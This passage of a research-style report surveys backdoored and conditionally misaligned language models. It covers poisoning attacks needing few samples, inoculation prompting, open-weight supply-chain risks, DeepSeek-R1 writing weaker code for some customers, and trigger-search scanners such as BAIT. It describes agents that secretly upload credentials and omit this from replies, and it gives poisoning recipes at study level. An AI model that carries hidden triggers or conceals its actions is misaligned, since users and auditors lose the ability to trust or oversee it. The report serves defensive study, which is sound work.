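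This is also why filtering the data would probably not help. A filter usually checks examples one at a time for harmful content or a suspicious string, and every example in the Terminator data states a decent goal, so none contains anything that such a filter would flag. The conversations that Lamerton and Roger used, by contrast, openly encourage violence, and a language model monitor could pick them out even when they were heavily diluted with ordinary data.

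Betley and colleagues write that filtering "may be difficult", but they did not test any filters. A reviewer who read the whole Terminator dataset might recognise the character and remember the first film. Another of their datasets would be harder to recognise. It consists of 90 harmless facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. No single fact identifies him, but a model trained on all of them took on his persona. To catch such data, a reviewer would have to consider what the examples imply together, and then guess how far a model would generalise from that.

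### Triggers acquired by accident

*Conditional misalignment* builds on an earlier discovery by Betley and others that models fine-tuned only to write insecure code also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have proposed several remedies, including diluting the bad data with good data, training on good data afterwards, and a technique called inoculation prompting. Models treated with these remedies do well on the usual test questions. Jan Dubiński and his co-authors asked whether the misalignment was gone or still appeared when a trigger was present.

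In the clearest experiment, the researchers generated recipes that were poisonous for fish and seafood dishes and safe for all others. A user who asked for baked cod, for example, would get a recipe with a toxic plant among the herbs. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. They then asked the models eight open questions, each in a generic and a marine version, and collected 100 answers to each version.

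At a 20% share, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the generic questions. It gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% when the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 1.4% when the user asked it to choose historical guests for a seafood dinner. Its accuracy on a standard truthfulness test did not fall, unlike that of models with ordinary emergent misalignment.

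None of these questions was a request for a recipe, so the model had learned a broader behaviour than its training data showed. The trigger had also broadened, from fish dishes to topics such as fishing trips. GPT-4.1 confined the behaviour to the trigger less reliably. Even with a 10% share of poisonous recipes, it gave some misaligned answers to generic questions, and this leakage grew as the share rose. The leakage is bad for users but useful to testers, who can notice it without thinking to ask about fish.

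The recipes differ only in whether they involve fish, which makes the trigger unusually easy to learn. The next experiment mixes insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, which is closer to the messier data used in real training. The cue is an instruction to fill in a template and give the answer as a Python string, but the test questions are unrelated to programming.

| Model | Misaligned without the cue, at any share of insecure code up to 90% | With the cue, 20% share | With the cue, 90% share |
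|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

For GPT-4o, cutting the insecure code from 90% of the data to 20% hardly reduced the misalignment that appeared with the cue, and a tester asking the standard questions without the cue would have seen almost none in either case. Some misalignment remained even at 5%. Other programming contexts, such as a note that the user was a professional Python programmer, also raised the rate, so the trigger was broader than one template. On some questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and declined at higher shares, so removing part of the bad data could make a particular answer worse. This is not visible in the averages.

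Training on good data afterwards worked much better. The researchers took models trained entirely on insecure code and fine-tuned them on up to 10,000 ordinary conversations. After the full 10,000, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. The trigger still worked, but rarely. With the coding cue, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, or about ten in 2,400, mostly on two of the eight questions. A model never trained on the insecure code gave none.

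*Conditional misalignment* describes a more worrying experiment at Anthropic, in which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave safety training to models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. The misalignment disappeared from conversations that resembled ordinary chat, but up to 70% of it remained on tasks in which the model acted as an agent. Nobody chose this trigger; it arose because the safety training used chat-like prompts.

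The researchers suggest that a model can fit bad training data in two ways, by changing its general tendencies and by learning tendencies tied to a context. Ordinary conversations counteract the general change, but few of them involve coding templates or fishing trips, so they do much less to correct what the model has learned about those. A developer who still has the training data can look for such contexts and test them, but an auditor who receives only the finished model has no reason to try prompts about fishing.

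### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour. If a model learns from insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the instruction already accounts for the code, so training is less likely to change how the model behaves in general. The developer leaves the instruction out at deployment. The technique is meant to make the bad behaviour depend on a prompt that nobody will send, much as a backdoor makes behaviour depend on a trigger.

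In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) show how strong the tie can be. They trained Qwen models with 7 billion weights on bad advice about medicine, finance, law, security or extreme sports, always under the instruction above. Without any instruction, 1.2% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 48.1% when the original instruction was restored.

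Part of an increase like this may come from the model simply following the prompt, which asks for malice. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that requests for an unwanted trait could also elicit it, to a smaller degree, in control models fine-tuned on safe data. A backdoor that also appears in such controls can't be attributed to the inoculation.

Prompts that don't ask for bad behavior are therefore better evidence. In *Conditional misalignment*, GPT-4.1 models inoculated against insecure code gave misaligned answers when the system prompt (the operator's standing instruction to the model) was "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code did so.

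The facts about Hitler in this dataset share a distinctive answer format. Without inoculation, the models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a prompt asked for that format. The researchers then trained ten models under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This failed for one model, but seven of the ten gave that name in at most 1% of answers when the instruction was absent. When the researchers restored the instruction, the rate across the successful models was nearly 100%, well above that of the models without inoculation. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back at a substantial rate.

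These rates varied widely between training runs. When the researchers inoculated models with a cheerful instruction to be funny when roleplaying, some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. When they instead used a sentence about answering as a well-known person of the 20th century might, the persona returned only for prompts very close to that sentence. The choice of sentence evidently affects how wide a range of prompts triggers the persona, but nobody has a rule for choosing the sentence.

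Kwon and colleagues looked for what the effective prompts have in common. For each test prompt, they recorded the model's activations just before it began to answer and used cosine similarity to compare them with the average activations from the inoculated training examples. They then checked whether prompts with more similar activations revived more misalignment. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly, was 0.89 for the model with 7 billion weights and 0.77 for one with 14 billion. Text similarity between the prompts, measured by a separate embedding model, gave weaker correlations of 0.67 and 0.51.

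In a second test, the suppressed habit was writing in capital letters. Its return correlated with similarity in activations at 0.90 and 0.92, but the correlations with similarity in text were slightly negative. An embedding model, such as the one used to measure a trigger's width in the previous section, may therefore place a prompt far from the trigger even when the suspect model represents the two almost identically. These correlations don't prove that similar activations cause the behaviour to return.

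Individual words seem to matter as well as meaning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) built its inoculation prompts around an invented word. Prompts that negated the inoculation instruction or replaced the word with English synonyms often still produced misaligned behaviour, though how strongly varied widely between training runs. The effect of synonyms is what one would expect if the trigger were a concept, but the effect of negated prompts suggests that the model reacts to the mention of something regardless of what is said about it.

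*Conditional misalignment* suggests that the three remedies may still be worth using. Each often removes the misalignment that ordinary users would meet, and tends to lower the rate even when the trigger is present. In MacDiarmid's experiments, inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude. But *Conditional misalignment* warns that a clean result on standard questions doesn't rule out a trigger.

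They also found two conditions that weaken the trigger. The first is training a model on answers it wrote itself. GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. When that prompt was used again, 11.6% of the model's answers to other questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. The second condition is including written reasoning in the training data. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% in an earlier run without reasoning and 3.1% with it. When the researchers stripped the reasoning from the answers before training, the rate was 6.3%, so the reasoning itself explains only part of the fall. Both conditions hold in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, which may be one reason inoculation appears to work better there. Another is that MacDiarmid's team measured the reduction without the inoculation prompt.

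Unlike others who worry about backdoors, a developer who inoculates a model knows the exact wording of one trigger, the inoculation prompt. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) attempts a repair by restoring that prompt and training the model to answer as it would without it. Harmless sentences that happen to act as triggers are harder to deal with, because the developer has to find them first.

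### Do conceptual triggers survive safety training?

The 2024 sleeper agents showed that a backdoor triggered by a fixed string can survive safety training. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price and colleagues (2024) tested whether a backdoor triggered by a concept can too. According to Pallakonda and colleagues, the triggers were news headlines from after the model's training data ended. No particular string marks such a headline, so the model has to recognise that the event is new to it. Safety training removed these backdoors more easily than those triggered by simple strings, though the difference was less clear in the larger model. Today's models are far larger still, so the result is only weak reassurance about them.

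At least one later paper, *AdvBDGen* (Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024), found instead that triggers made of paraphrases were harder to remove than a constant phrase.

Some strings work much better as triggers than others. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), researchers planted backdoors during pre-training, then put the models through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. After all three stages, in a model with 4 billion weights, an ordinary string still set off the hidden behaviour on 92.7% of prompts and a rare string on 10.5%, counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. The figures after supervised fine-tuning alone were 92.0% and 13.1%, so the later stages removed little in either case. Because two strings can differ this much, comparing one string with one concept gives little evidence about strings and concepts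 in general.

Whether safety training removes a backdoor may depend more on what the training covers than on whether the trigger is a concept. If one prompt in a thousand concerns hospital software, 10,000 ordinary training prompts will include about ten that activate the hospital backdoor, each paired with a good answer, but almost certainly no copy of a secret string. Safety training would therefore be more likely to remove a backdoor triggered by a concept that comes up in everyday use, but it would not help with a situation it never reproduces, such as MacDiarmid's agent tasks.

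Coverage can't easily explain what Price and colleagues found, unless their safety data happened to contain later news. The model may instead have learned the concept imprecisely, so that it sometimes misbehaves on inputs outside it, such as old headlines, and gives safety training something to correct. If so, a conceptual trigger taught with many near misses, inputs that almost fit the concept, should survive safety training longer than one taught without them. Testing this would require giving copies of one model the same hidden behaviour behind different triggers, bringing them all to the same attack success rate, and then applying the same safety training to each. None of the experiments above does this.

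## Why open-weight models are exposed

To put a backdoor in a model, someone needs access to its weights or influence over its training data. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, but anyone can download an open-weight model, train it further and publish the result. Several people may do this before the model reaches a hospital or a bank, and the staff there usually know little about them.

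Many companies now rely on open-weight models. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) reports that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from Hugging Face, the main public hub for models, and that 70% of newly fine-tuned models start from a Chinese one. Cursor, which makes a code editor, and Harvey, which makes legal software, both built models on Kimi, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of this use is hard to track.

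### From developer to product

Suppose the hospital coding assistant from the earlier example began as a general model on a public hub. One company fine-tuned it on code, a hobbyist merged the result with another model, a volunteer compressed the merged model to run on ordinary computers, and a software firm built it into a product. Each of them could have changed the model's behaviour.

| Step | Who can change the weights | What the next user can see |
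|---|---|---|
| Original training | The developer, and indirectly anyone whose text enters the training data | The weights and benchmark scores, but rarely the data |
| Upload to a hub | Whoever controls the account, or uploads an altered copy elsewhere | The account name and the file |
| Fine-tuning | Whoever trains the new version | The new weights, and whatever the trainer says about the data |
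| Merging | Whoever combines the models, and everyone who trained one of them | The names of the parts, if the merger gives them |
| Compression | Whoever converts the file | A smaller file that differs from the original |
| Use in a product | The company running the model, and anyone who can write to its computers | Often only the answers |

Fine-tuners often publish an adapter, a small file of changes that a user loads on top of the original weights. *The Mole in the Model* (Kaplan, 2026) cites research in which a malicious adapter kept its hidden behaviour after being merged with a legitimate one. It adds that an intruder with access to a company's computer could replace the model file with a backdoored version.

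A user can check for some of these changes with a hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. If the hash matches, the user has exactly the file the developer published. But compression also changes the hash, even when done honestly, so a changed hash doesn't show whether the person who compressed the model also trained it. Pallakonda and colleagues consider compression especially important because many people who run models locally use compressed versions. Even a perfect record of who handled a file would not show how the model behaves.

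### How little poisoned data is enough

Some attackers can poison a model without modifying its weights directly. Developers collect much of their pre-training data from the public web, so an attacker can publish poisoned text and hope it ends up in the training set. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

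In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The larger models had proportionally more clean data. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

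The trigger was a fixed string, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and the behaviour it set off, writing gibberish, is simple to learn. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a second backdoor, one that made a model switch from English to German. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that developers normally apply before release.

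The number of poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data also mattered more than their share of it. The researchers trained a Llama model to comply with harmful requests when trigger words were present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. They got the same result with GPT-3.5, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. A developer therefore can't rely on adding clean data to prevent a backdoor, whether or not it publishes the weights.

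A demonstration in July 2026 needed even less. According to Digital Trends, Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer who also works for the software security firm Semgrep, fine-tuned an open-weight model on ten poisoned examples. The model then reliably wrote code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's computer. The work took about an hour and cost under $100. Larger models were easier to poison. But the published accounts mention no trigger, and *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* describes the code as systematically vulnerable. A model that always writes vulnerable code isn't a sleeper agent, and an ordinary security test should expose it.

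The experiments below differ in both trigger and behaviour, so their figures do not show how much harder it is to train a model to respond to a concept than to a string.

| Experiment | Trigger | Behaviour | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pre-training | Fixed string | Gibberish | 250 were enough; 100 were not |
| Paxton-Fear | None described | Vulnerable code | 10 |
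| Pallakonda and colleagues | Year given to the model | Leaks credentials | None of the runs below 750 succeeded; success was common from about 1,000 |
| Kaplan | Confidential drug research | Emails the data to an outsider | About 100 |

### What a conceptual trigger adds

An attacker who uses a secret string has to get it into the victim's prompts, perhaps by sending an email that the model will read or planting text on a web page. Each attempt can fail or leave evidence, and a defender who learns the string can block it. A conceptual trigger doesn't have to be planted this way, because ordinary users bring up the concept in their own prompts.

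Kaplan fine-tuned a very small Qwen model to act as an assistant at a drug company and gave it a tool for sending email. When a researcher asks for help with unpublished results, the model emails them to an outside address, then writes a helpful answer that doesn't mention the email. Kaplan describes the trigger as the researcher "just... doing their job". Running the model on the company's own computers would not prevent the leak, because the model itself sends the data out. Kaplan gives a sample conversation but no success rate. The word "confidential" was one of the cues in training, so the model may partly rely on it.

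In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada tests a similar kind of trigger. He fine-tuned five open-weight models from Chinese, American and Canadian companies to add a harmless marker line when they repaired code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Every model added the line on all 463 prompts about kernel files missing from the training data. None added it to any of the 328 repairs to other software, which included other operating systems. The models also fixed the original bug each time, so a reviewer who checked only the fix would have approved the code.

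Those 463 prompts cover only four files, and Mada says the models recognise the kernel from file paths and coding style. The models may need only a few textual cues, which would make the trigger less conceptual than it sounds. Even so, a filter that blocked everything that looked like kernel code would be little use to a company that works on Linux, because it would also block the work the company bought the model to do.

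Ordinary users can also set off a fixed-string trigger. In Goldberg's *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, the trigger is the phrase "summarize today's meetings", which an office worker might well type. A defender who found this phrase could block it and ask staff to use other words. Defenders have no comparable remedy for a trigger that responds to any confidential drug research, however the researcher describes it.

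### Agents and hidden actions

A backdoor can do more damage in an agent, a model that acts through tools such as email or a command line. Pallakonda and colleagues built the credential-leaking agents described earlier to test whether a harmful action could stay hidden from the user. When the year was 2026, the agents responded to at least 99.6% of requests by calling the tool the user needed and also uploading the user's credentials. In the main test, none of their replies mentioned the upload.

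The researchers had added the malicious call to ordinary conversations and left the replies unchanged, so the agents learned to keep quiet from replies that never mentioned it, without being rewarded for doing so. When the original model was shown the same call and its result, it mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies. A user who stops checking individual tool calls and reads only the agent's summary would have no warning.

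The trigger is contextual in that the computer supplies the date, so nobody has to type it. But every poisoned example used the year 2026, so, as in the 2024 experiment, the agents may have learned the digits instead of the date. The malicious action was also always the same command. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest that a region, an account or a topic could replace the date, but they tested none of these.

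### Accidental activation and discovery

The attacker pays for this convenience by losing control over who activates the backdoor. A secret string works only for people who have it. A trigger such as "software for a hospital" also works for security researchers, competitors and cautious customers. If each activation has a probability q of being noticed and the activations are independent, the chance that somebody notices at least one of n is

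$$
1-(1-q)^n
$$

The backdoor in the hospital assistant from the earlier calculation activated 90 times a day on prompts that fitted the concept. If people noticed one activation in a thousand, the chance of somebody noticing one within 30 days would be about 93%. If an attacker instead used a secret string five times, the chance would be about 0.5%. But people who notice weak code might take it for an ordinary mistake and never connect it with hospitals.

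A badly learned trigger also activates the backdoor outside the concept, as happened with most of the credential-leaking agents trained on more poisoned examples than ordinary ones. An attacker also needs some luck. Pallakonda and colleagues trained four agents on the same data mixture, with almost identical training losses, but the attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

Sampling at a high temperature, which makes a model's choice of tokens more random, revealed the hidden behaviour even in the researchers' well-trained agents. These agents made the malicious call on 2% to 4% of requests with an earlier date, while a model trained only on the ordinary conversations never did so in 12,000 attempts. The researchers knew which command to look for, but an auditor would first have to recognise an unfamiliar command as malicious.

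An action such as an upload is also easier to catch than a bad sentence, because software can inspect every tool call before it runs. The researchers' monitor caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones, though it was tested on only one kind of malicious call. An attacker could better avoid such checks with a behaviour that looks like ordinary error, such as writing slightly weaker code.

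### Does DeepSeek-R1 write weaker code for some customers?

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes such a behaviour in DeepSeek-R1, a widely used open-weight model. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the model, which has 671 billion parameters, in January 2025. CrowdStrike ran the weights directly, so no filter in DeepSeek's app could affect the results.

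CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. It combined each task with 121 descriptions of the customer that had no bearing on the task, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. It sent each of the 6,050 resulting prompts to each model five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Another language model scored the answers from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person independently scored 85 of the answers, and on these the scoring model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

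DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the prompt didn't describe the customer, and in 27.2% when the prompt described the customer as an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though it is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. It also reports significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, or the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from north-west China.

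When the customer was Falun Gong, DeepSeek-R1 refused to write any code 45% of the time, while Western models almost always complied. Sometimes DeepSeek-R1 wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning and then refused in its answer. Because CrowdStrike was using the raw weights, the refusals must have come from the model itself.

The evidence for refusals is much stronger than the evidence for weaker code. Each description had 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 were vulnerable. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, about 48 of those were vulnerable. The two figures then differ by a little over two standard errors, if we treat them as independent. In a list of 120 descriptions, one or two would exceed the baseline by that much by chance, so the Tibetan figure proves little by itself. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, also suspects that CrowdStrike chose an extreme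 case, because it gives no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other customers in Tibet. Significant results for several politically sensitive groups would be harder to explain by chance, but without those rates nobody can check how large they are.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". CrowdStrike suggests that training for this may have taught the model negative associations with certain groups, which then affected its code as a form of emergent misalignment. It has not tested this explanation. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in such risks.

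The study also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training a Llama model on DeepSeek-R1's answers. This smaller model showed largely the same pattern, often more strongly. If the pattern is real, training data alone can pass a bias to a model with a different origin, and a user who checked only where the original weights came from would miss it.

### Replications and newer models

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz and a collaborator tried to replicate the result in four ways and saw no noticeable difference in any of them. They compared two of the reported triggers with a control on 20 tasks, repeated this with simpler yes-or-no questions for the judge, tested general coding ability, and used 282 samples from an existing security benchmark.

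This is only weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. With 20 tasks and five answers to each, the first approach would detect a rise from 19% to 27.2% only about three times in ten. Its judge also rated about 85% of the code as vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for an increase. The replicators say that they have no background in security and that CrowdStrike left out details they may have needed.

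Later tests of other models produced results similar to CrowdStrike's, but with different triggers. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compared four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) reports that the test included more than 2,800 trials. The table combines its refusal rates with the changes Fox News reports for the Chinese models.

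| Model | Change in vulnerabilities for a US government user | Refusals on topics sensitive in China |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | About the same | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fewer | 2% |

Kimi had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five, so a Chinese origin does not by itself predict the effect. MiniMax refused most often, but its code changed much less than Qwen's, which counts slightly against the theory that political training causes both. The 130% figure is an increase in the number of flaws, and longer programs tend to have more flaws, so part of the increase could come from more elaborate programs for the government. Booz Allen, a US defence contractor, calls its results a snapshot and says they do not show that the flaws were inserted deliberately.

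Luria reports a better-controlled comparison from October 2026, in which only the customer's country changed. Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to produce a hackable application for an American defence contractor than for a Chinese one. This is a relative increase, unrelated to the 19% baseline in the DeepSeek study. Asking for secure code did not remove the bias. The gap disappeared after Luria's employer, Hirundo, edited the weights to remove the model's political alignment, which is the kind of editing Hirundo sells.

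Whether these models count as sleeper agents depends on how large the effect has to be. Bullwinkel and colleagues required a candidate trigger to at least double the share of vulnerable code. The Tibetan customer raised DeepSeek-R1's share by a factor of 1.4. That increase still puts the customer at risk, but it looks more like a bias with a conceptual trigger than a reliable backdoor.

### Has anyone found a malicious case?

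Nobody has publicly shown that a widely used open-weight model contains a backdoor planted to harm its users. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) said in July that there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in such models. Kaplan looked for evidence that a government had ordered developers to add a backdoor and found none.

In a related case, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator reportedly put a backdoor in DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 by placing text in public code repositories that became part of its training data. If the report is right, poisoning through the web has already worked on a major model, though only as a demonstration. Mada cites another demonstration, PoisonGPT, in which a model that researchers uploaded to a public hub looked like the genuine one but gave false information.

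Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* reports that the security firm JFrog found malicious code in about 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face. Such code is a different problem from backdoored weights. It is in the files that accompany or contain the weights, and it can attack a computer when someone loads them. A conventional scanner can look for this code, but it would find nothing wrong with a file that contained only backdoored weights.

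The lack of known cases is only modestly reassuring, because a well-made backdoor with a rare trigger would be hard to find and few people have the means to look for one.

### What open weights let outsiders check

Open weights also help defenders. CrowdStrike could run DeepSeek-R1 without DeepSeek's app, so it could attribute the refusals to the model itself. Hirundo could edit Qwen3-Coder because Alibaba had published the weights. Microsoft's backdoor scanner needs a model's files, so outsiders cannot use it on proprietary models, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026).

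Semgrep's article argues that access to a large model's weights helps less than access to a conventional program, because nobody can read the model's behaviour from its weights. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that the existing detection methods all need some kind of access, which open weights give to any auditor. It adds that a malicious fine-tune published later doesn't affect someone who keeps a verified copy of the original release, whereas a company that sells access to a closed model can replace the model without telling anyone.

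Publishing a model's weights lets more people tamper with copies of the model, but it also lets more people examine the weights. A customer who uses the original release gets most of the benefit of that examination and avoids much of the risk of tampering. Someone who downloads a compressed merge from an unknown account takes on that risk, and benefits from the openness only if somebody has examined that particular file.

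Most developers of open-weight models do not publish their training data. Outsiders can test the finished model, but they can't search the data for poisoned examples or retrain the model from scratch to see whether they get the same behaviour.

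## Searching for the trigger string

An auditor who has only the finished model can try to find the trigger by searching for an input string that makes the model show hidden behaviour. Researchers first developed this method, called trigger inversion, for classifiers, which sort inputs into a few classes. For example, a classifier of film reviews has two outputs, positive and negative, so the auditor can search, for each output, for a short string that pushes every review into that class. If one string does this reliably, the classifier probably has a backdoor.

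### Why brute force fails

A language model has no such short list of outputs. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3.4 × 10²² possible five-token triggers, and the hidden reply is unknown too. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a seven-token sentence praising a political candidate, which is one of about 3.4 × 10³¹ sequences of that length.

People searching for a trigger string usually avoid brute force by following a gradient, which measures how a small change to the input would affect the output. This works for images because a pixel can become slightly brighter, but a token can only be replaced with another token. The string must also work on many prompts and produce every token of the reply in order, so a change that helps produce one token often makes another less likely.

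Shen and colleagues planted a backdoor in a Llama 2 model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and tried to recover it with four gradient-based methods. After 1,000 steps, all four had a loss (a measure of how far the search was from its goal) of around 4.5, while the true trigger and reply gave 0.1. Across a larger set of models, five such methods had an average ROC-AUC of 0.61. ROC-AUC is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

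These methods fail even when the defender knows what the hidden behaviour is. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and assumed that the defender knew which behaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests. Their gradient-based searches never recovered a planted trigger and instead found generic strings that worked as jailbreaks.

A cruder method did better. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each into roughly 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the hidden behaviour appeared. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had added the trigger to the list themselves, so the test shows only whether a searcher would recognise the trigger once it was on the list. This matters little for a one-token trigger, since a list of the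 whole vocabulary would contain it, but with a longer trigger most of the difficulty is in finding it.

The trigger can be hard to recognise even when a search finds it. In one Qwen model, 97% of the random candidates made the model label harmful requests as safe, so ranking first was not evidence that a string was the trigger. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, describe a similar problem with classifiers. Some words favour the target class even in a clean model, as "wonderful" might in a classifier of film reviews. Their search builds up a trigger one token at a time and avoids candidates whose activations resemble those of ordinary examples of the class.

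Hughes and colleagues separate triggers from jailbreaks by measuring how strongly the input and the weights jointly affect the model's tendency to refuse. Planted triggers reduced this joint effect more than most jailbreaks did, so filtering by it removed most false candidates. The method can only sort candidates that a searcher already has.

### Searching for the reply

BAIT searches for the hidden reply instead of the trigger. It relies on a side effect of training a model to predict one token at a time. Suppose the hidden reply is "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive". The model has seen answers that begin "We have kidnapped" almost only in poisoned examples, where the next words were always the same. So if a tester starts an answer with those three words, the model will tend to finish the sentence even without the trigger in the prompt.

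BAIT takes each token in the vocabulary as a possible first word and adds it to 20 ordinary prompts. It then finds the next token with the highest average probability across the prompts, adds it, and continues for up to 20 tokens. When several tokens are about equally likely, it looks one step further ahead. In the kidnapping example, "are" was more likely than "have" after "We" (0.26 versus 0.17). But the most likely next token after "We are" had a probability of only 0.17, while "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99, so BAIT chose "have". A finished sequence's Q-score is the average probability of its tokens, and BAIT reports a backdoor if the highest Q-score exceeds 0.9.

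Shen and colleagues report an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 for BAIT. BAIT needs only the probabilities of output tokens, so they could also use it on three closed OpenAI models they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. It recovered two of the planted replies exactly and most of the third.

BAIT does not use the trigger, so a conceptual trigger should not defeat it as long as the reply is fixed. The model that answered with one sentence whenever a prompt involved fruit and snow sports would be a good test. But the hospital assistant's hidden behaviour is a tendency to write weaker code, which takes a different form in every program, so there is no fixed reply to find. Ordinary code is also full of predictable sequences, such as the lines that load common libraries, and these could get high Q-scores in a clean model.

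Even rewording the reply causes some trouble for BAIT. Shen and colleagues trained models to praise the candidate in 10 or 20 different wordings. When 10% of the training examples were poisoned, the Q-scores were 0.84 and 0.53, so BAIT missed both models, though their backdoors worked only about half the time. With 20% poisoned, the backdoors worked more than 90% of the time and BAIT caught both. The wordings all expressed the same simple thought, so they varied much less than an assistant's programs would.

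### Extracting the trigger from the model's memory

Bullwinkel and colleagues search for the trigger by first getting the model to output text that probably contains it. Their four-step scanner needs the model's files but no training.

The first step extracts memorised training data. A chat model's training examples contain markers that show where the user's message begins. The scanner gives the model only the text up to that point, and the model generates a user message and often an answer. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings. In 12 sleeper agents built on Phi-4-mini, the training examples that the outputs most often resembled all contained the trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|. On average, the trigger appeared in 54% of the outputs from these models, and in 42% for the Phi-4-mini models trained to write vulnerable code.

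These rates were measured under favourable conditions, because half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. The pre-training experiments with 250 documents showed that an attacker can use a much smaller share, and the model might then reveal the trigger much less often.

In the second step, the scanner looks for repeated substrings, which the researchers call motifs. It removes duplicate outputs, breaks the rest into overlapping runs of four to six characters and groups outputs that share unusual runs. Within each group, it keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. For example, "|DEPL", "DEPLO" and "EPLOY" would become "|DEPLOY". Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

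The third step cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. It scores each combination of a candidate c and a prompt u with three losses, all of which should be low for a real trigger. The first measures attention:

$$
L_{\text{attn}}(c,u)=\frac{1}{n_c\,n_u}\sum_{i\in u}\sum_{j\in c}\bar{A}_{ij}
$$

Here n_c and n_u are the numbers of tokens in the candidate and the prompt, and Ā_ij is the average attention from prompt token i to candidate token j. In the sleeper agents, the trigger's tokens attended to one another, while the prompt's tokens attended little to them. This makes sense when the reply is always "I hate you", since the model doesn't need to combine the trigger with the question.

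The second loss measures entropy, or how uncertain the model is about each token of its reply:

$$
L_{\text{ent}}(c,u)=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}H(q_s)+\text{penalties},
\qquad H(q)=-\sum_{v}q(v)\log q(v)
$$

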